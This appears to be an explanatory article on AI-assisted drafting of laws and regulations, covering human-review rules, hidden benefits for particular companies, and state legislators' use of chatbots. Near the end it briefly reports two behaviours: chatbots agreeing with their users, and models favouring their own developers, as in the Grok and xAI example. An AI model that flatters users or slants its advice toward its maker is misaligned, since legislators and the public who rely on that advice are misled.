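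Expert drafters used to have more influence over tax bills. TaxProf Blog describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before writing any text. At that point, members had often agreed only on the concept. The blog suggests that AI drafting may be the last stage in a long decline of such expertise.

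In 1986 Congress still worked from concepts rather than statutory text, and this did not prevent hundreds of transition rules favouring particular taxpayers. The experts who turn concepts into text can write a favour more skilfully than anyone else. Working from concepts also makes favours harder to detect, because nobody can count the beneficiaries until the text exists. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began requiring statutory text before it debated a bill, which gives reviewers something to test.

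Agencies do more of their drafting in public. They normally have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments, respond to the significant ones and state the final rule's basis and purpose. A company that narrowly misses an exemption can object during the comment period if it notices the exemption in time. But none of these steps requires the agency to say who benefits. The closest requirement is in the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, which generally makes agencies estimate how many small businesses and other small entities a proposed rule will apply to. That estimate counts only small entities the rule covers, so it could easily miss a large company that an exemption spares.

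Congress's disclosure rules for earmarks, limited tax benefits and limited tariff benefits concern a clause's beneficiaries. The rules apply, and have the same gaps, whether a person or an AI model wrote the clause.

### A person must check the output

Most official rules on AI require a person to check its work. The Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) presents the U.S. House policy, announced that September, as a foundation for more detailed rules. FedScoop's *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House* lists human oversight, comprehensive policies and testing among the committee's safeguards. Australian parliamentary staff may use Copilot to help with drafting and research but must review its output, according to their parliament's *AI transparency statement*.

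Individual offices can be stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may not use AI to generate final products such as speeches, and the office makes unannounced checks.

| Source of the rule | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives | In force | AI may not finalize legislation |
| Senator Slotkin's office | In force in one office | No AI-generated final products |
| Parliament of Australia | In force for staff | Staff review AI output before using it |
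| Inter-Parliamentary Union | Voluntary | Label documents with the AI tool and version |
| UAE white paper | Planned | An authorised person stays in charge of each critical decision |
| Ascher | Proposed | Reviewers see the prompts, and riskier uses get more review |

The Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that advises the government on procedure, issued recommendations in 2023 on using algorithms to find outdated or redundant rules. The recommendations promote transparency and public participation, which could help an outsider notice a suspicious repeal.

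None of the requirements in the table makes anyone find out who benefits. A careful reviewer could follow all of them and still approve the Eskhall exemption, because it contains no invented citation or confidential data. Ascher's proposal would help most with an instructed benefit, because the prompts, like a full drafting record, might contain the official's request.

Ascher also argues that an agency shouldn't use a model for a task if checking the answer takes as much work as doing the task. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, for example, but would struggle to check whether it is consistent with every relevant precedent. The same applies to disguised benefits. If a model answers that Eskhall meets a clause's conditions, an official can check the firm's licence and payroll in minutes. But checking an answer that nothing in a 1,000-page bill favours a single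 company means repeating the whole search.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

None of these accounts identifies a disguised benefit in an AI-drafted law or rule. Politico reported that neither chamber of Congress had voted on a bill that turned out to be entirely AI-written. Monique Priestley, a Democratic legislator in Vermont, told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists' AI-written text getting into a bill without proper legal review, but Priestley didn't know of any examples.

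This is weak evidence that such provisions don't exist. One congressional staff member told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it. To confirm a case, a reporter would have to discover both the hidden beneficiary and the use of AI. If reporters found one in ten hidden beneficiaries and could establish AI's role in one in ten of those, they would confirm only one case in 100.

The drafting errors that officials have reported aren't evidence of targeting either. If a programme divides a fixed sum among the states and a careless definition leaves out Washington, D.C., each of the 50 states gets slightly more, but none gains enough to be a likely sponsor. A wrong citation can give somebody a large, unplanned windfall, much as the badly worded estate tax deduction did in 1986. Unexplained near misses, like Corrow Canning's, are a better sign of targeting.

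Random errors can make a law look biased. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes that affect companies, ten helpful and ten harmful. The companies report nine of the harmful mistakes but only one of the helpful ones, and the drafters correct those ten. The finished law then contains nine mistakes that help companies and one that harms them, although none was deliberate. A reviewer who examined only the finished law might suspect favouritism, but the earlier drafts would show that the original mistakes were evenly split.

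### Fact-checking a lobbyist during a hearing

AI could help most in legislatures with few staff. South Dakota has about 60 people helping its legislators with research and drafting, the smallest legislative staff in the country, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). Kent Roe, a state representative there who also has a full-time job, uses xAI's Grok to refine bills and look for similar laws in other states. A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that 44% of state legislative staff used AI for work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024.

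Vermont's legislators have no offices or paid staff of their own. Priestley uses AI to check lobbyists' claims while they testify, and told The Economist, "I've actually caught lobbyists in lies." A legislator could use AI in the same way to ask which companies meet an amendment's conditions and which narrowly miss them. Lobbyists usually already know whom their amendment would help, so the answer would give a legislator without staff more new information than it would give a lobbyist.

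Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, and that AI might be better than some of them. He added that more senior staff, and eventually the members, check those drafts. A writer on TaxProf Blog hopes that a drafter could use AI to recreate some of Hussey's questioning by going back and forth over a policy before settling on the text.

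How much a chatbot helps depends on what legislators ask it. Priestley pointed out that legislators often look for support for something they already want to pass, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. A specific question, such as which companies a date in the bill excludes, is safer because the legislator can check the answer.

Roe sometimes runs the same prompt "ten times or a hundred times over" to find the right answer. Repetition shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, and the majority answer is often more reliable than any single one. But repetition can't remove a bias that affects every answer, such as the preference some models have shown for their own developers. If Grok consistently favoured xAI in advice about an AI bill, Roe could get the same biased answer a hundred times.
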